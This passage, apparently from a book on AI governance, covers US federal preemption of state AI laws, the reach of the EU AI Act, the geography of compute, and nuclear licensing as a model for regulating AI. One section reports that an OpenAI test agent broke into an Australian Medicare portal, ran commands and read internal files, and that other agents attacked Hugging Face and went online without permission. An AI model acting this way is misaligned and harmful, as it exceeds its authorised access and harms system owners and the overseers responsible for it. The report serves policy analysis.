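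A request from someone with power over you may leave you little choice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The Supreme Court called this a form of censorship, although the commission had never formally banned a book. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech.

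An AI developer that sells to the government, or needs licences from it, has similar reasons to agree. After June 2026, every American developer also knew that the Commerce Department could shut off a model with a letter. Pressure of this kind is worse than a statute because the company loses nearly as much freedom but has no published standard to meet and no order to challenge in court, and voters may never find out what officials demanded. A request is acceptable if officials make it openly and treat a company that refuses no worse than one that agrees. If they cannot accept a refusal, they should get the power from the legislature.

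### How federal law displaces US state law

In a federation, the national legislature may have to share the right to regulate AI with regional governments. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting US state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal law explicitly displaces US state law, from implied preemption, where a court infers the displacement.

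Courts infer preemption in two situations. Field preemption applies when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that Congress must have meant to leave no room for others. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule on carrying immigration papers because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registering foreigners. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the US state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a car crash argued under local law that Honda should have fitted an airbag. The Court held that federal law preempted her claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

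Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so there is little basis for arguing field preemption. Opponents of US state laws on AI have therefore also looked to the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the US states, and courts have inferred that those states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, even where Congress has not legislated. Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

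*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but nearly all of what they eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of larger pens. All nine justices rejected the argument that this effect on other states made the law almost automatically invalid. They disagreed about how to compare the law's burden with its benefit, but five voted to dismiss the producers' case.

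A developer who challenged SB 53 after *Ross* could not win just by showing that California's rules changed how it worked in Texas. SB 53 treats Californian companies the same as others, and writing a report costs little compared with training a frontier model. The developer would have a better argument if it never offered the model in California, because the pork law in *Ross* applied only to meat sold there. New York reduced the risk of such a challenge by limiting its Act to models with a link to New York.

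### Attempts to stop the US states

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried express preemption of state AI rules without proposing federal rules to replace them. A clause in their budget bill would have barred US states and their cities for ten years from enforcing almost any regulation of AI models or automated decisions. Hung (2026) warns that a federal statute could "erase the space for any local voice". eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the clause's opponents. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

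Trump then tried to do something similar by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging US state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to US states whose AI laws officials considered "onerous".

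An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a Californian statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days. The Justice Department may sue, but a judge must decide the cases under existing law. The condition on broadband money puts more pressure on legislators, although a US state that lost funds could argue that Congress set the programme's terms and the president may not add his own.

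Colorado was the main test. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring did not discriminate, so it could have applied to the twelve-person hiring firm. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature passed a replacement that relies on giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already expressed doubts when he signed the original law.

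On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's 2024 Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any US state law, so the FTC still has to identify a conflict. Executive Order 14365 had suggested that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers may be requiring the developer to deceive people, which federal law forbids. This could be a good objection to a badly written rule on outputs, but a duty to report accidents doesn't seem to require any deception.

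Courts would also give the statement little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's opinion that its approval of a drug's label preempted local lawsuits. After *Loper Bright*, judges have even less reason to accept the FTC's opinion of how far its statute reaches.

### The FRONTIER Act and the floor

Congress, unlike the president and the FTC, can expressly preempt US state laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 legislators in 42 US states opposed the draft. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers a narrower subject but sets no time limit on preemption. It would stop US states from imposing "new substantive obligations"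 on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and decide which AI systems their own governments buy.

Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but the wording is less clear. Under the bill, no US state may "adopt or enforce" new obligations, and a court would have to decide whether a duty that California already imposes is new. The part on incident reports is also broad. It covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", and its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds one. A US state might therefore be unable to require a small company to report that its medical model had injured patients, even though the federal Act would place no duty on that company.

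ARI made a similar complaint about laws that protect patients and consumers. Its president, Brad Carson, also objected to the timing. The federal scheme depends on private auditors whom the government would have to license, and he expects that market to take years to develop, while preemption would begin at once. In the meantime, nobody would carry out the audits of developers that Illinois plans to start in 2028.

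The bill gives US states a part in enforcement. Explaining the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called this "cooperative federalism" and said it would prevent the federal government from becoming a "single point of failure". Under the July text, a state attorney general could receive developers' reports and sue over violations, but the US Attorney General could halt the lawsuit by filing one over the same violations. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case to put the state's on hold.

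The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override only US state laws that are less protective than the federal one. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so any bill it does not pass will have to be reintroduced.

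Suppose the new statute required developers to report serious incidents within ten days. It would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. A developer could meet every deadline by reporting within 72 hours, so different deadlines cause little difficulty. Different definitions are harder to compare. If one US state counts stolen model weights as an incident only when somebody is hurt, and another counts every theft but exempts small developers, neither law is plainly more protective. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole statutes or individual duties, and who should make the comparison first.

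### One set of rules or many

The technology industry's main complaint is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the chief economist of CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. He predicted that preempting such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The savings estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and no independent body has confirmed it.

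Differing rules burden small companies far more than large ones. If a company had to file a separate $50,000 report in each of 20 US states, it would spend $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but half the revenue of a hiring firm earning $2 million. The cost objection is therefore weakest for laws such as SB 53, which apply only to companies that can afford frontier training runs. It is stronger for laws on the use of AI, many of which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

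Conflicting laws are a more serious problem than numerous ones. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA's Matt Schruers mentioned laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that the industry wanted a harmonised national approach rather than preemption "for its own sake".

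A better argument for national rules on frontier models is that a single model serves the whole country. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework, as described by Biometric Update, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". If California required a developer to change how it trained a model, people in Ohio would get the changed model without having voted for anyone in Sacramento. If California did nothing and the model helped start an epidemic, people in Ohio would die too. On Christiano's theory, people whose interests are this closely connected should decide together, which favours Congress.

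This argument supports a national rule, but not a ban on state rules when no national rule replaces them. Under the failed moratorium, people in California and Ohio would both have lost the protection of their own legislatures and received nothing from Congress in return, which is hard to see as giving them an equal say.

Supporters of local rules also value experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single US state could serve as a "laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country, and Fiefia used the same comparison at the December debate. AI policy offers some evidence for it, since the FRONTIER Act borrows the US states' compute threshold and, like Illinois, requires outside audits. But few of the local laws have been in force long enough to produce results, so Congress would mostly be copying untested provisions. It is also hard to learn from experiments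 how well rules prevent disasters that may never happen. If California and Texas both go five years without an AI catastrophe, that won't show whose rules were better.

Local experiments work much better for common harms. Colorado could require employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, and another US state could require bias tests. Researchers could then compare how often qualified applicants failed to get interviews in each state. People in different places also reasonably disagree about how much to restrict employers, and local rules let more of them live under laws they support than a national rule would.

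### Europe and China

In principle, the EU's central institutions have fewer powers than Congress. Under the principle of conferral, the EU may act only where its member states have given it power in the treaties. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising because it went beyond the EU's power to improve its internal market. The AI Act rests mainly on the same power, and it does not apply to AI that member states use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

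Subsidiarity is a further test in areas where the EU shares the power to legislate with its member states. The EU may act only if the member states cannot achieve an aim well enough themselves and the EU could achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal, and the Commission must normally reconsider it if they cast a third of their votes against it. The Court of Justice has never annulled a law solely for breaching subsidiarity, so the principle mostly makes officials explain why they want to act at EU level.

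Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, which is sensible because 27 national authorities examining the same model would duplicate work and might disagree. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The rules are largely uniform, so a member state usually cannot add its own safety requirements for the same product, though it may give workers more protection when employers use AI. Americans who want uniform rules could cite the EU as a precedent, but the EU wrote common rules before it stopped member states from adding their own.

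A country can have many local experiments with very little self-government. China allows such experiments but does not treat them as a right. In 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted regulations to promote their AI industries. Shenzhen, which the national legislature has specially empowered to make some of its own laws, let companies try out certain low-risk AI products before national standards existed. The central government can copy a local rule that works or end one that does not, and the experiments give it much of the information that Brandeis wanted from a laboratory. But Shenzhen's residents have no protected power to keep a rule that Beijing dislikes, and they do not freely elect the officials who write the rules.

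### Which level for which matter

The best level of government to make a rule depends mainly on where the harm would fall and whether a company can follow different rules in different places. An employer can easily use one hiring procedure in Denver and another in Dallas, but a developer cannot train a model separately for each city.

| Matter | Most suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons, containment of agents, serious incidents | Central, with regional officials able to enforce the rules | One failure could harm people everywhere |
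| Exports of chips and model weights | Central | Regional governments do not conduct foreign policy |
| AI in hiring, insurance and consumer services | Regional, above a national minimum against discrimination | Most of the people affected live there, and results are easy to compare |
| Children's use of chatbots | Both: a national minimum with stricter local rules | Children everywhere need basic protection, but communities differ about the rest |
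| Noise, water and land for data centres | Regional and local | Neighbours bear the costs |
| AI that public bodies buy | Each government for itself | It answers to its own voters for how it treats them |

Fiefia, who wants US states to keep making rules, accepts a similar division. He would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and give Congress the catastrophic risks that cross state borders. Butler would have Congress pass a national law that matches the strongest protections US states have adopted.

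The table shows who should regulate once the central government is ready to act. If Congress has the better claim to regulate frontier models but does not use it, California, like any government, still has good reason to protect its own residents. In that case, it should choose rules that other places can accept, such as requiring reports and published safety plans, and be more reluctant to ban a model that people elsewhere want.

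Congress should also override those rules only when it has federal ones to replace them. It could let each local duty lapse on the day the matching federal one takes effect, so Illinois' audits would continue until licensed federal auditors started work. Developers would face two sets of rules for a year or two, a fairly small burden for companies that spend billions of dollars on a model.

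## How far may a state's AI rules reach beyond its borders?

Congress can settle a dispute between California and Ohio over AI, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and Australia. A country that wants protection from a foreign developer therefore often has to make extraterritorial rules, which apply to people or conduct outside its territory. International law limits who may make such rules, and it limits their enforcement much more strictly.

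### When international law lets a state make rules

The oldest basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including what foreigners do there. An act can happen in two countries at once, as when someone fires a rifle across a border, and both countries may prosecute.

Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place entirely abroad but has substantial effects at home. An American court used it in 1945 against foreign aluminium producers who had agreed production quotas outside the United States. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version limited to effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

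Nationality gives a state jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The protective principle covers foreigners abroad who threaten a state's vital interests, for example by forging its currency or spying on its government.

The classic case on these limits began in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. Turkey convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that no rule of international law allowed this. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote. It held that states may generally apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. It found no such rule in this case, because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship.

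States later used treaties to reverse the *Lotus* result for ship collisions. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice called the *Lotus* approach the "high water mark of laissez-faire" in international relations. Many lawyers now think a state must show a genuine connection with whatever it regulates.

The *Lotus* court also held that a state may not use its power on another's territory without permission, and this part of the judgment has lasted better. Computers make this rule easier to break. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and copied files from their computers in Russia. Russia later opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

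### One model in four countries

Suppose an American company trains a model in Norway, runs it on servers in Singapore and sells it to people in Brazil. All four countries have some jurisdiction over it.

| Country | Basis for making rules | What it can enforce at home |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (training) | Territory | Inspect the data centre or stop the training run |
| Singapore (hosting) | Territory | Order the data centre's operator to switch the model off |
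| United States (ownership) | Nationality, and territory for decisions managers make there | Fine the company or take its managers to court |
| Brazil (use) | Territory and effects; protection of vital interests if, say, the model's agents attacked the central bank | Block the service, stop local payments or seize local property |

Norway's power ends once the company moves the weights to Singapore, because Norway then has nothing left to switch off. Brazil has more power than its place in the table suggests. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had disobeyed court orders and had no legal representative in the country. X appointed one and paid its fines, and the service returned in October. Brazil did not need American help, but the block cut off millions of its own residents, and it would not have worked against a company with no Brazilian users.

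International law gives none of the four countries priority. If Norway told the company to keep its training records for ten years and the United States told it to delete them, the company could not obey both. Courts sometimes defer when another country has a stronger interest in a case, but they have no firm duty to do so.

### Article 2 of the EU's AI Act

The EU bases its jurisdiction over AI mainly on territory and effects. Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work. Another clause covers foreign providers and users of an AI system if its output "is used in the Union".

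This clause is very broad. If the twelve-person hiring firm were in Canada and an employer in Munich paid it to rank applicants, the Act would cover the firm even though it had never sold software in Europe. The main rules for hiring systems, however, have not yet taken effect. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, but Article 2 omits the word. A court may therefore have to decide whether the Act binds the firm when a customer in Toronto forwards a ranking to a German branch the firm has never heard of. Binding the firm only if it could have foreseen that use would be fairer and closer to the effects principle.

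The clause on output covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so the rules for those models apply only if the developer offers them in the EU. Before doing so, a foreign developer must appoint a representative there for the Commission to deal with, unless its model is open source and poses no systemic risk.

Under the preamble, providers should also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, regardless of where they trained the model. A developer that copied books lawfully in Japan would still have to respect European authors' objections if it wanted to sell the model in France. The EU can defend this as a condition of sale, since a developer that doesn't sell in Europe may follow Japanese law. But the developer cannot remove the books from a finished model just for French customers, so in practice the condition affects what it does in Japan.

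### Why European rules spread

Companies sometimes follow European rules in countries where the EU has no jurisdiction. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She explains that it needs a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also concern something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate products.

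Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so a European rule on training is likely to change the model that everyone gets. A company can vary a model's features and availability by region much more cheaply. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month while it made changes. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. European rules can therefore deprive Europeans of a product without changing it for anyone else.

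This market pressure needs less justification than Article 2, under which the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply. A developer that gives its Kenyan customers a model tested to European standards is making its own commercial choice. Kenyans had no vote on those standards or on the developer's previous practices. They would have a stronger complaint if the EU designed a rule to change how companies treat people in Kenya, because the EU would then be using its market to govern people it does not answer to.

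### The countries that host the chips

A state with neither a frontier developer nor a huge market might still have the data centres. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first attempt to map where companies can rent AI chips. In October 2023 they listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

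They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the chips. Most countries had no region. The table counts the regions that offered each of the three chip types they found; some regions offered several.

| Location | Regions with any of the chips | H100 (2023) | A100 (2020) | V100 (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
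| Australia | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All other countries | 49 | 1 | 20 | 42 |
| Total | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

China had more cloud regions than the United States, but almost all of the newest chips were in the United States, partly because of US export controls. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". Compute North countries could check a developer's work before training began, while Compute South countries were mostly limited to interrupting a service. "Compute Desert" countries, which host no public cloud chips, could do neither.

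The census counted places rather than chips, and it left out Google's own chips and companies' private data centres. It is also three years old. It recorded no AI chips in the United Arab Emirates, which has since begun to build an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

A state that hosts data centres can easily lose its leverage, because a developer that dislikes its rules can rent chips elsewhere for the next training run. Many data centres outside the United States also belong to American companies, which the United States can regulate on the basis of nationality. A host that wanted strict rules would do best to agree on them with other hosts first.

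### The breach at Medicare

In 2026 Australia had to deal with a foreign model that nobody in the country was using. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

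The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw totals and file names that were not public, but that the portal held no individual patients' data. OpenAI said its models had also accessed other Australian government websites.

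OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. The company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". It notified Australia only by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws.

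The government was slow too. Its systems had not detected the breach, staff did not see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his "extreme concern". Five days later, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported OpenAI's apology and its plan for an Australian task force.

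On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He promised to give notice immediately in future, even with incomplete facts, and to review tests back to November 2025. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify.

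On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", while the country's AI Safety Institute would run independent tests. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Some recommendations are less definite than the announcement suggested. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. The fourth suggests protecting companies that report promptly. The government has not published the review itself.

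### What Australia could enforce

Australia's right to make rules about the breach is hard to dispute. The agent read and created files on an Australian government system, so at least part of the event took effect in Australia. Intrusions into government computers also come close to the vital interests that the protective principle covers.

Australia's Criminal Code already forbids unauthorised access to restricted data. It applies even to someone who acts entirely abroad if a result occurs in Australia, although the Attorney-General must then approve the prosecution of a foreigner. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which would be very difficult because OpenAI's staff appear not to have known about the breach for weeks.

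*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) reports that some Australians wanted a prosecution anyway. But federal police told the inquiry that they had not started investigating, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (HeadTopics). This is a strange reason, since the victim was the government. The HeadTopics article also states that the agent broke no current law. *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, calls the legal position unclear, which is more accurate, because no court has considered it.

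The review suggested a new offence that would apply when a company "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent its model from doing harm and the model then does harm. Under that offence, a prosecutor could ask why OpenAI let an agent without its usual safeguards use the internet, weeks after staff had seen other agents go online without permission. Australia could not fairly apply the new offence to the June breach, but the offence would give developers a reason to contain their agents in future.

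Enforcement would depend on what a company has in Australia. OpenAI has an office in Sydney and has announced plans for a large data centre there, so it has property and business to lose. Some companies have neither. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American company that had collected photographs of faces from the internet, to delete its images of Australians. In 2024 the regulator announced it would take no further action, and it is unclear whether Clearview complied.

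American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Australia can ask the United States to extradite a person, but not a company. Even the parliamentary inquiry relied on goodwill, because a committee in Sydney could not compel Altman to come from San Francisco.

Báo Quảng Ninh reports that the planned standards would bind frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. That condition would make the standards easier to enforce, but they would not cover a developer that had no Australian business and tested its agents carelessly abroad. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it mostly exempts testing before release. A duty to notify victims should depend on where the harm occurs, even if a state can punish only the companies within its reach.

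### Should people abroad have a say?

Australians cannot vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI in the United States, and they may want different rules from those Americans choose. In an August 2026 survey reported by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This explains why people may vote on their own country's laws, and it seems to give Australians a say in American rules on testing agents. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle would require letting almost everyone vote on almost everything. He reasoned that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until voters have made it, so the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision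 might affect.

Nozick had already offered a simpler counterexample, in which four men propose to a woman. Her answer greatly affects all of them, but they do not get a vote on whom she marries. Supporters of the principle can reply that she has a right to decide for herself, while nobody has a right to expose strangers to a dangerous experiment. That is true, and it shows that the strangers need protection, but it does not by itself show that they need a vote.

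The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who must obey the rules. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state's border controls coerce foreigners too, so foreigners should have a democratic say in them. But Australians do not have to obey American safety rules, so the principle would give them no say in those rules. It would, however, give OpenAI's American staff grounds to object to Australian rules they could not vote on. It seems wrong that a manager who might pay a fine has a stronger claim to a say than a person who might die in an epidemic.

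The principle is a stronger objection to the June 2026 order that suspended Claude Fable 5, which excluded people because of their nationality. The political philosopher David Miller argued in reply to Abizadeh that keeping someone out is not coercion if she still has reasonable alternatives. On that view, an Australian who could use another company's model had little to complain about. She would have had a stronger complaint if every good model had been American and the US government had barred her from all of them.

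Neither principle convincingly justifies letting Australians vote in American elections. But both support weaker rights, such as the right to give evidence to an American agency before it sets safety rules, to be told promptly of a breach, and to seek compensation in American courts. The United States could grant these rights without giving up any control over its own laws.

### The duty not to harm other countries

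International law already gives people abroad some protection without giving them a vote. From the 1920s, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The two countries agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is "clear and convincing evidence" of that injury. It held Canada responsible, although a private company owned the smelter, and set limits on emissions.

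The International Court of Justice has since broadened the idea. In 1949 it held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it required an environmental assessment before work that might cause significant harm across a border. The state must take reasonable care, but it does not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

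The duty would probably not cover the Medicare breach, which Albanese himself called minor. It would much more clearly cover an AI agent that shut down another country's hospitals. It would also matter what the US government knew. It may have had no reason in June to expect that a company's test would break into foreign computers, but it could not claim this about any break-in after the attack on Hugging Face. States still disagree about how far the duty applies to computer networks, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only physical consequences.

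This duty is the best answer to people who bear risks created abroad. It lets Americans choose how to regulate their developers, as long as their rules protect outsiders reasonably well. Its main weakness is enforcement, because Canada had agreed to arbitrate and the United States could refuse to over AI.

### International bodies with authority of their own

A state that refuses arbitration might accept a permanent body if its rivals had to accept it too. If one of the two racing companies in the earlier example were American and the other Chinese, neither government could bind both on its own. An international body could also protect countries in the Compute Desert, which often have no developers to regulate and too small a market to impose conditions.

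Most existing bodies only advise or coordinate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, which assesses evidence but cannot make binding rules. But some proposals would create inspections like the International Atomic Energy Agency's or let an international body forbid training runs.

An international body may lack legitimate authority even when states have signed its treaty. A dictator's signature is poor evidence that his people consent, and a small country may sign because a large one threatens its trade. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a more demanding test than state consent. Democratic states must continue to consent, and the body must avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own procedures and goals. It must also publish enough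 for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions.

Christiano prefers fair negotiations between states to a world parliament, because people in different countries share most of their affairs far less than fellow citizens do. His argument from equal say might seem to support a world parliament, since a catastrophe would threaten Ohio and Australia alike. But negotiation suits AI reasonably well, because the shared danger covers a few subjects, such as weapons and escaped agents, and not hiring software or chatbots for children.

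Critics have good reason to fear that powerful states would use such a body to rule everyone else. In 2004 the fifteen members of the UN Security Council ordered every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Most countries had no vote on the decision, while any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. The draft treaty on superintelligence, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, could have the same fault. If those two decided which countries got advanced chips, a small country could legally refuse to join, but the risk of losing access to chips would make refusing very difficult.

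Defenders can reply that powerful states and companies already impose risks on everyone else without asking. Even an anarchist such as Simmons would let outsiders stop a sufficiently grave danger. This reply justifies a body that enforces narrow limits on the powerful as well as the weak, with inspectors who can enter American and Chinese laboratories, but not letting those two governments exempt their own companies or decide what other countries' universities may teach. Smaller states should also help choose the body's leaders and be able to challenge its decisions before independent judges.

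A state acting alone should respect similar limits. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator wanted X to hide videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere. X had already blocked the videos in Australia, and a federal judge refused to extend the wider order, partly because it would have interfered with what people in other countries could see. Australia has a much stronger claim to demand that foreign developers keep their AI agents out of its computers, because that demand doesn't restrict what people in other countries may see, and Australia could accept the same demand from any other government.

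## Is energy regulation a sound model for AI?

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate usually borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and people who want licences for models often cite the licensing of nuclear power stations. States have unusually strong powers over energy. They decide who may build a reactor, what an electricity company may charge and which customers it must serve. But good reasons for controlling a reactor may not apply to a language model.

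### How to test an analogy

Testing a regulatory analogy requires identifying the facts that justify the state's power in the older field and checking which of them also hold for AI. The analogy supports borrowing only the powers that depend on those shared facts.

Driver licensing, for example, does not justify licensing chatbot users. States license drivers because an unskilled driver can easily kill a stranger and because a short test identifies many unskilled drivers. Neither reason applies to a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe, even though cars and chatbots are both powerful machines in wide use. The comparison is slightly stronger for someone who directs hundreds of agents with tools for breaking into software, since that person could harm strangers through carelessness, but nobody has devised a short test of the skill required.

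The comparison with energy regulation considers each government power separately, because AI might share the fact that justifies inspection but not the one that justifies price control. It also assumes that each power was a good idea for energy. If licensing rules make reactors too expensive, people may keep breathing smoke from coal plants, and a legislature that copied all of nuclear law for AI would copy that mistake.

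### How states control nuclear power

The traditional American procedure for licensing a nuclear plant has two stages. A company first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of possible accidents. When the plant is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating licence and submits the final design. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for one licence covering both stages, but the commission must still confirm, before anyone loads fuel, that the builders followed the approved design. The commission's inspectors then work at the plant for as long as it runs.

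Several facts justify this much control. An accident can contaminate a whole region, and people living nearby can do little to protect themselves. Compensation afterwards is not enough, because US law has capped the industry's liability since 1957. Engineers can also describe in advance how a reactor might fail. If a large pipe breaks, for example, cooling water escapes and the fuel heats up. For the usual type of American reactor, the company must show by calculation that the metal around the fuel would then stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). An official can check the calculation and refuse a licence if the temperature is too high.

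States also keep track of nuclear material much as a bank keeps track of cash:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 400 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. It receives 60 kg, ships 50 kg and has 408 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 410 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for. The cause may be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes or theft. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

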